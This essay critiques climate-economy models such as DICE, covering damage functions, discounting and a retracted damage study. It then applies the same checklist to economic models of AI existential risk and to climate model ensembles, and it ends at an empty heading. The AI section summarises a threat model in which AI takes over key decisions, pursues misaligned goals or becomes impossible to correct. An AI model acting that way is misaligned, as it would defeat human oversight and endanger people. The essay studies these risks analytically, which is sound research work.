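The coefficient 0.003467 comes from an estimate that 3 °C of warming would reduce output by 3.1%. Of this, 1.6% comes from a synthesis of published studies. Barrage and Nordhaus added 1% for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. They added another 0.5%, based on their own judgment, for effects the studies generally omit, such as biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest.

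The estimate fixes the curve at one point, and the rest of its shape comes from the assumption that damage is quadratic. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, tested this assumption on the 2008 version of DICE, which in effect used

loss = 1 − 1/[1 + (T/20.46)²].

Weitzman added one term to the denominator:

loss = 1 − 1/[1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754].

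The extra term is tiny at low temperatures and enormous at high ones. (Its exponent is the γ of 6.7 that Millner used to test the dismal theorem.)

| Warming | DICE 2008 | DICE 2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 50% | 99% |

At 3 °C of warming, Weitzman's damage curve lies between those of the two versions of DICE, so no observation of moderate warming could rule it out. At 12 °C, people keep 74% of their consumption under DICE's 2008 formula and 1% under Weitzman's.

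Weitzman chose the steeper curve's losses, 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C, because they seemed more plausible, not because he had derived them from evidence. He then solved for the two constants that would produce them. "All damage functions are made up," he wrote, "especially for extreme situations." The world was last about 10 °C warmer during the Eocene epoch, which ended 34 million years ago, so there are no economic data on warming that large. Weitzman cites a study of the human body's ability to shed heat, which found that at 11 to 12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person after about six hours. This makes a 26% loss hard to believe, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 80% or 99%.

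The choice of damage function matters even if catastrophe is improbable and far away. In Weitzman's example, consumption grows by 2% a year for 150 years, and then all the climate damage arrives at once. He sets η at 3 and the interest rate at 6%, so a dollar of damage at that date counts as about a hundredth of a cent today. He then uses a welfare formula to calculate the value of removing a 1% chance of 12 °C of warming, when the alternative is no warming. Removing that risk is worth 0.001% of consumption, now and forever, with the 2008 damage function and about 10% with the steeper one.

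Economic growth explains most of this ten-thousandfold gap. After 150 years, people are 20 times as rich as people are today, so a 26% loss still leaves them 15 times as rich, and hardly anyone today would make sacrifices to prevent that loss. But a 99% loss leaves them with a fifth of what people have now.

In the working-paper version of their study, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) "put a warning label" on their damage formula for large temperature increases and say that they fitted it to damage between 1 and 4 °C. Above 17 °C, the formula gives damage greater than total output. They consider the limited range acceptable because temperatures in their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. But a standard run lasts 500 years, and the working paper projects 5.4 °C of warming by 2150 under current policies. The model also uses a single central value for climate sensitivity, so its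 main results leave out the chance of reaching high temperatures sooner.

### Pindyck's and Stern's objections

Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that integrated assessment models are close to useless for evaluating climate policy. The modeller can choose the discount rate almost freely, the damage function has no basis in theory or data, and the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which Pindyck thinks matters most. A result such as "$66 a tonne" therefore largely reflects the modeller's assumptions, even though it looks like a measurement.

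DICE's forecasting record partly supports this. The 1992 version projected a carbon dioxide concentration of 399 parts per million and warming of 1.17 °C for 2015, both almost exactly right. But it projected world output of $42 trillion for that year, while the 2023 version puts it at about $118 trillion. Part of the gap comes from a change in how economists convert currencies, but Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call the history of output projections "a complete disaster". Nobody can run the same test on the damage function at high temperatures.

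Barrage and Nordhaus respond to complaints about simplicity by arguing that a model need not replicate the world, and that a small one can show the trade-off between present and future consumption more clearly than a large one. Other defenders add that every climate policy implies some value for the damage it prevents, so it is better to calculate that value openly. These are good reasons to use DICE to find out which assumptions matter, but weaker reasons to treat its central estimate as the answer. Despite his criticisms, Pindyck argues that uncertainty about a catastrophe gives early emissions cuts extra value as insurance, and that the long life of carbon dioxide in the air adds to this value.

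Nicholas Stern, who led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006, argued in 2013 that the models consistently understate the risk. He said that climate models leave out some of the most dangerous feedbacks, and that economic models then understate the consequences of the warming that the climate models do project. The economic models typically assume that the economy will keep growing and that damage reduces output only in the year it occurs.

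At 2% a year, an economy grows about sevenfold in a century. If 6 °C of warming then takes 12.5% of output, as in DICE, people are still more than six times as rich as today. If climate change instead lowers the growth rate from 2% to 1%, the economy grows only 2.7-fold and ends up 63% smaller than it would have been at 2%. In DICE, damage slows growth slightly because it leaves less to invest, but productivity keeps rising on a path the modellers fix in advance.

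Multiplying output by (1 − Ω) also implies that extra goods can make up for a worse climate. Weitzman prefers to subtract the harm from utility separately, because more consumption may be a poor substitute for a habitable region. He warns that this choice alone can make "a huge difference".

Some of DICE's simplifications, however, favour action. The model assumes that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, which makes emissions cuts cheaper than they would be in practice. Another simplification weakens the case for action. Clean technology in DICE improves on a fixed schedule, but in reality it improves faster when governments and companies invest in it. In a variant of the model that allows for this, the best policy is heavy early investment.

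### The dispute over discounting

Economists often write the discount rate as r = ρ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and ρ is the rate at which people discount future utility because it is in the future. They include ηg because later generations will probably be richer.

Stern's review used a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 1, which gave a discount rate of about 1.4%. Nordhaus used a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2 at the time, which gave about 5.5%. Damage of $1 million 100 years from now is worth $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

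Nordhaus argues that the discount rate should match what investments earn. If $4,700 invested today would grow to $1 million in a century, spending more than $4,700 now to prevent $1 million of damage then would leave future people poorer than they needed to be. This argument depends on someone investing the money, and on the proceeds being able to make up for the damage. Stern argues that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. Weitzman agrees, and quotes the economist Frank Ramsey's view that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible". But treating generations equally does not by itself settle the rate. Weitzman sets ρ at zero and still gets 6%, because he uses an η of 3 and growth of 2%.

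The 2023 version of DICE uses a near-term discount rate of 4.5%, made up of a 2% return on safe investments and half of a 5% risk premium. Adding the premium makes sense if emissions cuts are worth most when the economy does well, as they would be if damage were always a percentage of output. Without the premium, the rate would be 2% and the social cost of carbon would be about $176. Barrage and Nordhaus admit that the evidence for using half the premium is thin. In a catastrophe that made everyone poor, emissions cuts would be worth most when people had least, and the risk adjustment should lower the rate. The steepness of the damage function thus affects the discount rate as well as the size of the loss.

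DICE also lowers the discount rate for distant years because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. If growth is slow, people in the distant future will be poorer than expected and will value an extra dollar more.

### Random draws from the wrong equation

Modellers often deal with uncertainty by running a model thousands of times, drawing values for climate sensitivity, growth and damage at random from chosen distributions. The resulting range covers uncertainty about these values but not the possibility that the model's equations may be wrong, although it can be mistaken for the full uncertainty.

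Suppose an analyst replaces the constant in the 2008 damage function, 20.46, with draws from a very wide distribution. A 99% loss at 12 °C requires a constant of about 1.2, which also gives an 86% loss at 3 °C. No value gives small damage at 3 °C and near-total ruin at 12 °C, so if Weitzman's curve is right, drawing more values for the quadratic's constant will not reproduce it.

### What the modellers changed

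In 2017, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended changing how the government calculated the social cost of carbon. Researchers have since built models from separate modules for population and growth, climate, damage and discounting, so specialists can replace one part without rebuilding the others. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses one such model, GIVE, to estimate the cost at $185 a tonne with a near-term discount rate of 2%. The US government's figure at the time was $51. GIVE's 5–95% range is $44 to $413 and, like any such range, depends on the model's structure.

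DICE has also changed. Barrage and Nordhaus nearly doubled the damage coefficient of the 2016 version and explicitly included tipping points, though they assume that damage from tipping points also grows with the square of warming. Tripling the new coefficient, to match a more pessimistic literature review by Howard and Sterner, raises the social cost of carbon from $50 to $124, and the 2 °C limit then passes a cost-benefit test. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, a 2020 study, had already put a newer damage function into the 2013 version and found that warming of around 2 °C was optimal.

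At a 2% discount rate, the social cost of carbon is $176 per ton of CO2 in DICE and $185 in GIVE. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that recent estimates from different models are similar when they use the same discount rate. This agreement is somewhat reassuring about moderate warming, but it is little evidence about warming of 6 °C, for which none of the models has data.

### A retracted estimate

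A damage estimate can be fragile even when it comes from a large dataset. In April 2024, *Nature* published a study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They used forty years of records from about 1,600 regions to estimate how weather affects economic growth, and projected that climate change would lower world income by 19% by mid-century and by 62% in 2100. The 2100 figure was roughly three times as high as similar earlier estimates (Retraction Watch, 2025).

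By November 2024, the NGFS, a network of central banks and financial supervisors, had adopted the damage function for its long-term scenarios. It noted that projected losses had increased significantly as a result (NGFS, 2024).

In August 2025, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang showed that data from Uzbekistan accounted for much of a *Nature* study's estimate of economic damage from climate change. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at the wrong exchange rate, which made the country's output appear to jump in 2000. Woodward and Ballard (2025) report in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that excluding Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%.

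Christof Schötz raised the different problem that neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together. If 1,600 regions moved in perfectly matched groups of 20, they would provide only 80 independent observations, and the true margin of error would be about 4.5 times the one calculated by treating every region as independent.

After the study's three authors corrected the data and changed their method, their estimate for mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too substantial for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025, planning to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored correlations between distant regions with linked economies. NGFS (2025) warned users about the affected results and promised a new method for its next long-term scenarios,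 due at the end of 2026.

The errors do not mean that damage is small. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends drawing on many projections instead of one, which would have limited the effect of these errors. Pooling projections helps less when many studies share the same gaps. According to the article, one common method leaves out deaths and sea-level rise, while another leaves out deaths from wildfire smoke and effects on growth. Researchers are also still correcting the estimates. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper from November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner find that ignoring differences in warming between seasons understates the effect on growth by about 16% of the usual estimate.

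### The US government abandons the number

US agencies have used the social cost of carbon to assess regulations since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Friedman reports that the official figure was $42 a tonne under President Obama, less than $5 in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. The drop to less than $5 came mainly from counting only damage within the United States and using higher discount rates, rather than from new findings about the climate.

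In January 2025, President Trump signed an order that disbanded the working group responsible for the estimates and criticised their "poor basis in empirical science". According to Argus Media, the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025), issued in May, predicted that agencies would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions, because the uncertainties were too great.

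Pindyck and Stern had also stressed the uncertainty, but concluded that the danger might be larger than the models showed. Leaving the damage out of a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and hardly any climate economist would defend that figure.

Fewer federal rules now use the social cost of carbon. The Environmental Protection Agency rescinded greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Air Act*), and Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026) reported in September that the agency was about to do the same for power plants. Some states are still interested in the concept. Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reports that the new energy plan of Virginia's governor refers to it.

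### A checklist

The faults that critics found in climate models can occur in any model that joins a technology to an economy, including economic models of AI risk. Anyone who reads one could check the following:

- Does the result depend on outcomes far outside the range of the data?
- Would another curve that fits the same data lead to a different policy?
- Can the harm slow growth, kill people or become permanent, or does it only lower output for a year?
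- Which harms are missing, and has the model therefore valued them at zero?
- How far does the answer move when the discount rate changes by one percentage point, and what justifies the rate?
- Does the stated range cover different equations, or only different numbers in the same equations?
- Does the result survive the removal of any one country, dataset or study?
- Do technology and growth follow a fixed path that the policy would in fact change?
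- Does the model assume that everyone will carry out the policy perfectly?

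## Economic models of AI risk

Several economists have built models that weigh the benefits of AI against the risk that it kills everyone, or that calculate how much to spend on reducing that risk. These models can show how a given probability of catastrophe should affect decisions. They cannot be used to estimate that probability, because they all take it, or the danger it is calculated from, as an input.

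### How much risk would faster growth justify?

In the simpler of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. But each year of running the AI carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Consumption grows to e^(0.1T) times today's level, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT).

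Another year is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v,

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at 6 for the average American. A life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, about six times annual consumption of $40,000. If δ is 1%, the AI should run until v reaches 10.

As people get richer, extra goods matter less compared with extra years of life, so v rises. How fast it rises depends on η. If η is 1 (logarithmic utility), v is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years, with a 33% risk of extinction over that time. If η is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4%. If η is 3, the total risk is 2%.

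With η = 1, raising the annual risk δ from 1% to 2% lowers g/δ to 5. This is below 6, so the AI should never run, and the acceptable total risk falls from a third to zero. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up".

Even if people knew the risk, they would disagree about whether to take the gamble. With η = 2 and δ = 2%, the average American should refuse it, but someone who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 and should accept it. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

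In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk, followed by permanently faster growth. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in this model.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) gave the limit as 2% or less for an η of 2 or 3, but the table supports this only for an η of 3.

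Halving the death rate matters so much because diminishing returns apply only to consumption. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year plus the annual death rate, which is also 1%. Cutting the death rate to 0.5% lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of wellbeing worth a third more. A 25% risk of losing all future wellbeing would exactly cancel that gain. Higher consumption accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

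This result is very sensitive to discounting. Jones also tries a discount rate of −0.45% instead of 1%. The rate can be negative because it is net of the birth rate. With infinite consumption, the acceptable risk then rises to 91% for an η of 2 or 3 if AI halves the death rate. If AI does not affect the death rate, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% for an η of 2 and 0.9% for an η of 3.

Jones points out that the calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, an equivalence many people would reject. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds a pause for safety work, as well as growth that does not depend on advanced AI, and finds that they weaken the case for accepting high risks.

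### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and starts from a simple calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

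The calculation gives the value of removing the whole risk, but money may remove only part of it. Jones therefore assumes that if each of N people spends x, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The danger comes at the end of ten years, η is 2, and future generations are given no weight.

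Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years on reducing AI risk, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk without this spending is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3% of GDP. If Jones counts one future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%.

Jones then drew ten million combinations of inputs at random, with δ₀ anywhere from 0 to 2% and φ anywhere from 0 to 1. The best share of GDP averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%. When δ₀ could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

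Spending nothing is best when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, or δ₀ were 0.1%, the product would be below 1.

### An apparent error in the units

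The baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, can't be the best policy at the value of life that Jones assumes. It would cost each person about $134,000. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 per person, about a quarter of the cost.

The March 2025 working paper seems to mix two units of time. It measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's consumption, so it understates the cost of spending by a factor of ten. If both are measured in years, T drops out of the condition, the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

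With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending would be worthwhile only if the removable risk exceeded about 1.2 percentage points, rather than 0.5 as in the baseline. On a rough estimate, some spending would be worthwhile in about one in six of Jones's random draws, instead of two in three. The ten million draws could not reveal the problem because they all used the same equation.

The simple calculation of 5% of GDP a year does not have this error. But 5% is the most that people should be willing to pay to remove the whole risk, and spending that much may not remove it.

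### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones treats extinction as something that happens once or not at all. Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that appear later. In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, they divide the path to catastrophe into four steps:

- AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁).
- It takes over the most important decisions (p₂).
- Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃).
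- If its goals are good at first, it later proves impossible to correct when they need to change (p₄).

The probability of catastrophe is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 19%. If AI is certain to arrive and the other three probabilities are 30%, 30% and 50%, the total is about 20%. The totals are similar, but in the first case there is an even chance that such AI never arrives, while in the second it always arrives but usually stays under human control. Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates of the four steps, so they made up illustrative numbers and did not predict a total.

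They describe several ways things could go wrong after an AI takeover. The AI may not care about people. It may pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or that includes something lethal. Side effects of its economic activity may build up until they threaten human survival. It may also stop working after people have come to depend on it.

The paper then calculates how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept. In the main example, η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) The planner should accept certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. The two limits are closely related because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 carries 0.28% of the total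 weight.

The acceptable immediate risk rises to 45% if η is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if η is 2. Jones's limit for an η of 2 was 4.9%, about 4,000 times as high.

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about how much better life is than death. Growiec and Prettner give death a utility of zero and measure consumption in multiples of a minimum at which life also has zero utility. Their results for η = 1, 1.5 and 2 all match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. With η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth 2(√47,000 − 1), or about 430, years' consumption. Jones values it at 6 years' consumption, based on what people pay to avoid danger.

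Setting starting consumption to 16 in Growiec and Prettner's model would make a year of life worth 6 there too, and would raise the acceptable risk in their main example from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that a planner should build such AI only if it is almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on the scale chosen for consumption.

Their estimates of willingness to pay are less fragile. They assume η = 1, because a planner with a higher η would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe. Suppose there is a 1% risk of immediate extinction, and a further 1% risk that the AI is uncorrectable and causes extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove both risks, across the growth and discount rates they try. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 25%.

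If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the 25% falls to about 20%, and the low end of the range falls from 12% to about 7%. These sums are still large, but the planner pays them forever in return for guaranteed complete safety, which no real safety programme can offer.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that models of this kind assume a misaligned AI would harm people. The paper argues that economists should study what incentives such an AI would have to help or harm people. Growiec and Prettner do give reasons to expect conflict, such as competition for energy, but they assume in their calculations that misalignment leads to extinction.

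### GATE, a growth model without a catastrophe

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is closer to DICE, and its developers call it an integrated assessment model. Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, has three parts that form a loop:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
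2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and do more work on each one.
3. Automation raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in AI.

A shortage of workers limits growth in an ordinary economy, but in the GATE model, investment can add the equivalent of more workers, so growth can accelerate. Several things can slow this growth, including the cost of building factories quickly, limits on energy, and tasks that AI can't yet do. For example, if AI did nine-tenths of the work on a project instantly but the rest still took people as long as before, the project would finish only ten times faster.

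Epoch AI advises users to rely on GATE mainly for these broad patterns and calls the model's numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". These predictions depend on the settings a user chooses and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

In a review titled *Comments from Ryan*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt praised how GATE handles the reinvestment of money from automation, but called some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. AI might speed up research or chip manufacturing in ways GATE does not allow. Greenblatt's median expectation was faster progress than in GATE's 95th-percentile scenario. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and was unsure whether the model already included some of the effects that seemed to be missing. The review still illustrates how one model's wide range of outcomes can leave out a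 view that an informed person considers typical.

None of GATE's three parts or two optional additions includes a chance that AI kills people or escapes control. The model assumes a planner who maximises the present value of consumption. One of the additions allows for companies investing too little in AI research because they ignore its benefits to others, but GATE can't represent the possibility that they invest too much because they also ignore the risks to others. GATE resembles DICE without the damage function, so its results can't show whether rapid automation is worth the risk.

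To be useful, a catastrophe term would have to make the risk depend on how capable AI is and how much safety work people have done. Growiec and Prettner explain that adding a constant annual risk of extinction has the same effect as raising the discount rate by that amount, so a 1% annual risk would turn a rate of 3% into 4%. The planner would care less about the future but would have no reason to buy safety, because nothing the planner did would change the risk.

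### Newer models of safety and speed

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). Part of the risk accumulates with each month that a capable system is in use, and part with each increase in capability. Developing AI more slowly therefore adds to the first part and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the time to make AI safer.

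Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). The starting probability of 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and corresponds to H = 1.39. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability to 51% (H = 0.71). If the starting probability is 25%, the same kind of policy lowers it to 14%. H falls by about half in both cases, so the initial risk hardly changes the proportional benefit, though it clearly affects whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

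The benefit also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk near 1% without delaying AI by more than a year. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months in all. In the main scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety work, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings alone would take 34 months and the regulator could not meet both goals.

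Gan's regulator controls a single company, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing companies that each divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread across more companies, more goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, companies in the model keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A planner who maximises everyone's welfare would stop, so models that assume such a planner may be a poor guide to what will happen.

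*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something else. If AI could extend the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 400, a 90% risk of immediate death would leave the expected number of years unchanged. Bostrom's finding is an extreme form of Jones's result about halving the death rate. It depends on how likely such medical progress is and on leaving out future generations.

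### The climate checklist applied to AI

The faults that critics found in climate-economy models appear here too. The table applies several of the checks to the four main models.

| Check | Jones on growth | Jones on spending | Growiec and Prettner | Epoch AI's GATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What lies far outside the data? | 10% growth for decades | The effect of vast safety spending | 30% growth forever | Near-total automation |
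| What harm is included? | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction after a takeover, but not misuse or accidents | None |
| What supports the value of life? | Choices about small risks | Choices about small risks | An assumed scale | Not used |
| Does growth respond to policy? | Only through the choice to use AI | No | Only through the choice to use AI | Yes |
| Does the range cover different equations? | Two models | No | Several kinds of danger, one form of utility | Optional additions to one structure |

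All four also assume that one decision-maker can carry out the best plan. None gives much weight to a catastrophe that leaves survivors, even though it would call for different preparations, such as storing food.

### Some spending, but how much?

The case for spending something on safety does not depend on the details of any of these models. In the 2025 talk, Jones suggested that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of its GDP. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The spending is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability that all of them die by at least 1 in 34,000, even without counting foreigners or future generations.

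If the risk is 25%, as the concerned forecasters believe, the programme would have to remove only about one part in 8,500 of it. If the risk is 0.1%, as the skeptics believe, it would have to remove about 3%. Both seem achievable, though the second is far from guaranteed. Safety research could even increase the risk if it also made AI more capable. The case for cheap measures is stronger, because they need to achieve less. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but $100 billion is 2,000 times the 2020 figure.

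The right amount to spend, by contrast, depends heavily on the inputs. If the units in Jones's spending model are corrected and the other baseline values are left unchanged, a 25% risk would justify spending about a quarter of GDP for ten years. A 0.1% risk would justify spending nothing, because the model assumes that even the first dollars achieve little. Better evidence about which safety measures work could therefore change the answer as much as a better estimate of the risk, and it may be easier to get.

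## Ensembles of models and sets of scenarios

The economic models of AI risk disagree with one another, and all of them need a probability of catastrophe as an input. Climate scientists deal with disagreement between models by running many of them on the same experiments and reading the results together as a model ensemble. For anything that depends on human choices, they use scenarios. *Uncertainty in climate analysis* (2025), from the UK Government Actuary's Department, uses the term "model uncertainty" for the first problem and "scenario uncertainty" for the second. People who study AI have begun to borrow both ensembles and scenarios.

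### How climate scientists compare models

A climate model divides the air and ocean into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells. Clouds are smaller than the cells, so each research group approximates their effects in its own way. Since 1995, groups around the world have run a common set of experiments on their models and shared the output through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). "Coupled" means the models join the atmosphere to the oceans, ice and land.

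In one experiment, each group suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model and tracks the warming. Quadrupling is two doublings, so the model's climate sensitivity is about half of the warming at which it would eventually settle. In another, the concentration rises by 1% a year, and the transient climate response is the warming when it has doubled, after 70 years. The groups also simulate the climate since 1850, which they can compare with measurements, and the coming century under several emissions scenarios.

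Scientists can compare models in an ensemble to see which results depend on one group's choices. GAD reproduces two IPCC maps of projected change by the middle of the century, one for temperature, based on 34 models, and one for rainfall, based on 33. Hatching marks the areas where fewer than 80% of the models agree on whether the quantity will rise or fall. The models often agree well on temperature but differ a good deal on rainfall in some places.

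### Why a share of models is not a probability

Climate models tend to make the same mistakes, because research groups share code and make many of the same approximations. So if 27 out of 30 models project less rain for a region, that does not mean the chance of less rain is 90%. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models is only as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three, and adding more models can never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

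CMIP's models are not a random sample either. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues, in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, describe CMIP as an "ensemble of opportunity", a collection of whatever models exist. Each group tries to build the best model it can, so the results cluster around the groups' best guesses and few cover the extremes. Similarly, if 30 doctors each name the single most probable diagnosis and all say flu, the patient could still have a rarer disease.

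The models can also all omit the same process, in which case counting them gives no information about its effects. Some simple models suggest that Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100, and scientists still dispute how seriously to take them. If an ensemble lacked the relevant ice processes, the share of its models projecting such a rise would be zero, however many models it contained.

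The IPCC recognizes that the range of model results can understate the uncertainty. In 2013 it judged that the range holding 90% of the model results for future temperature was only "likely" to contain the real outcome, which in IPCC language means a probability of at least 66%. This raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to as much as 34%. But as Katzav and colleagues point out, researchers who study the effects of climate change typically take their inputs from inside the model range, so their work leaves out the IPCC's allowance for other outcomes.

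### When a probability distribution misleads

Katzav and colleagues would prefer scientists not to use probability distributions for future climate at all. They say a probability can represent a frequency, a degree of belief or how far the evidence supports a claim, and that a precise number can misrepresent any of the three. Temperatures averaged over tens of thousands of years keep fluctuating and never settle on a mean, so there may be no stable frequency to report. A scientist may know that one rainfall model is better than another without having any idea how good either is. And if two plausible models of El Niño give chances of 20% and 80%, reporting 50% hides the conflict in the evidence.

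They accept two ways of justifying a distribution. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about four in ten of the days for which they gave a 40% chance. Astronomers can rely on a theory of gravity so well confirmed that they know how much their simplifications matter. Projections for late this century have neither kind of support. The greenhouse effect is firmly established, but scientists have no comparably strong theory for working out how a model's faults with clouds and ocean patterns affect its projections. A model's success in reproducing the past provides only limited support, because the future climate will be different and a rival model might have matched the past equally well.

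Katzav and colleagues argue that experts can't fill this gap because they don't know which possibilities their models leave out. They apply the argument even to work such as Sherwood and colleagues', which combined several kinds of evidence about climate sensitivity. An explanation nobody has thought of might account for all of that evidence just as well.

Katzav and colleagues prefer to describe outcomes as possibilities instead of giving a probability distribution. Le Cozannet and colleagues did this for the IPCC's estimate that under high emissions the sea would probably rise by 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. They treated every value in that range as fully possible and gave values outside it a lower degree of possibility. Katzav and colleagues' second-best option is to keep the distribution, base it on experts who reflect the real diversity of opinion, and warn users that it is unreliable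 to an unknown extent.

The argument is convincing for regional rainfall, where models are nearly the only source of information, but less convincing for global climate sensitivity. Evidence from satellites, the historical record and the ice ages makes a sensitivity of 8 °C far less credible than 3 °C, and an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs to know roughly how much less. No amount of evidence could answer the argument, because someone can always suggest that there is an explanation nobody has imagined.

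An AI catastrophe fails both of their tests outright, since it has neither a track record nor a well-confirmed theory.

### Hot models

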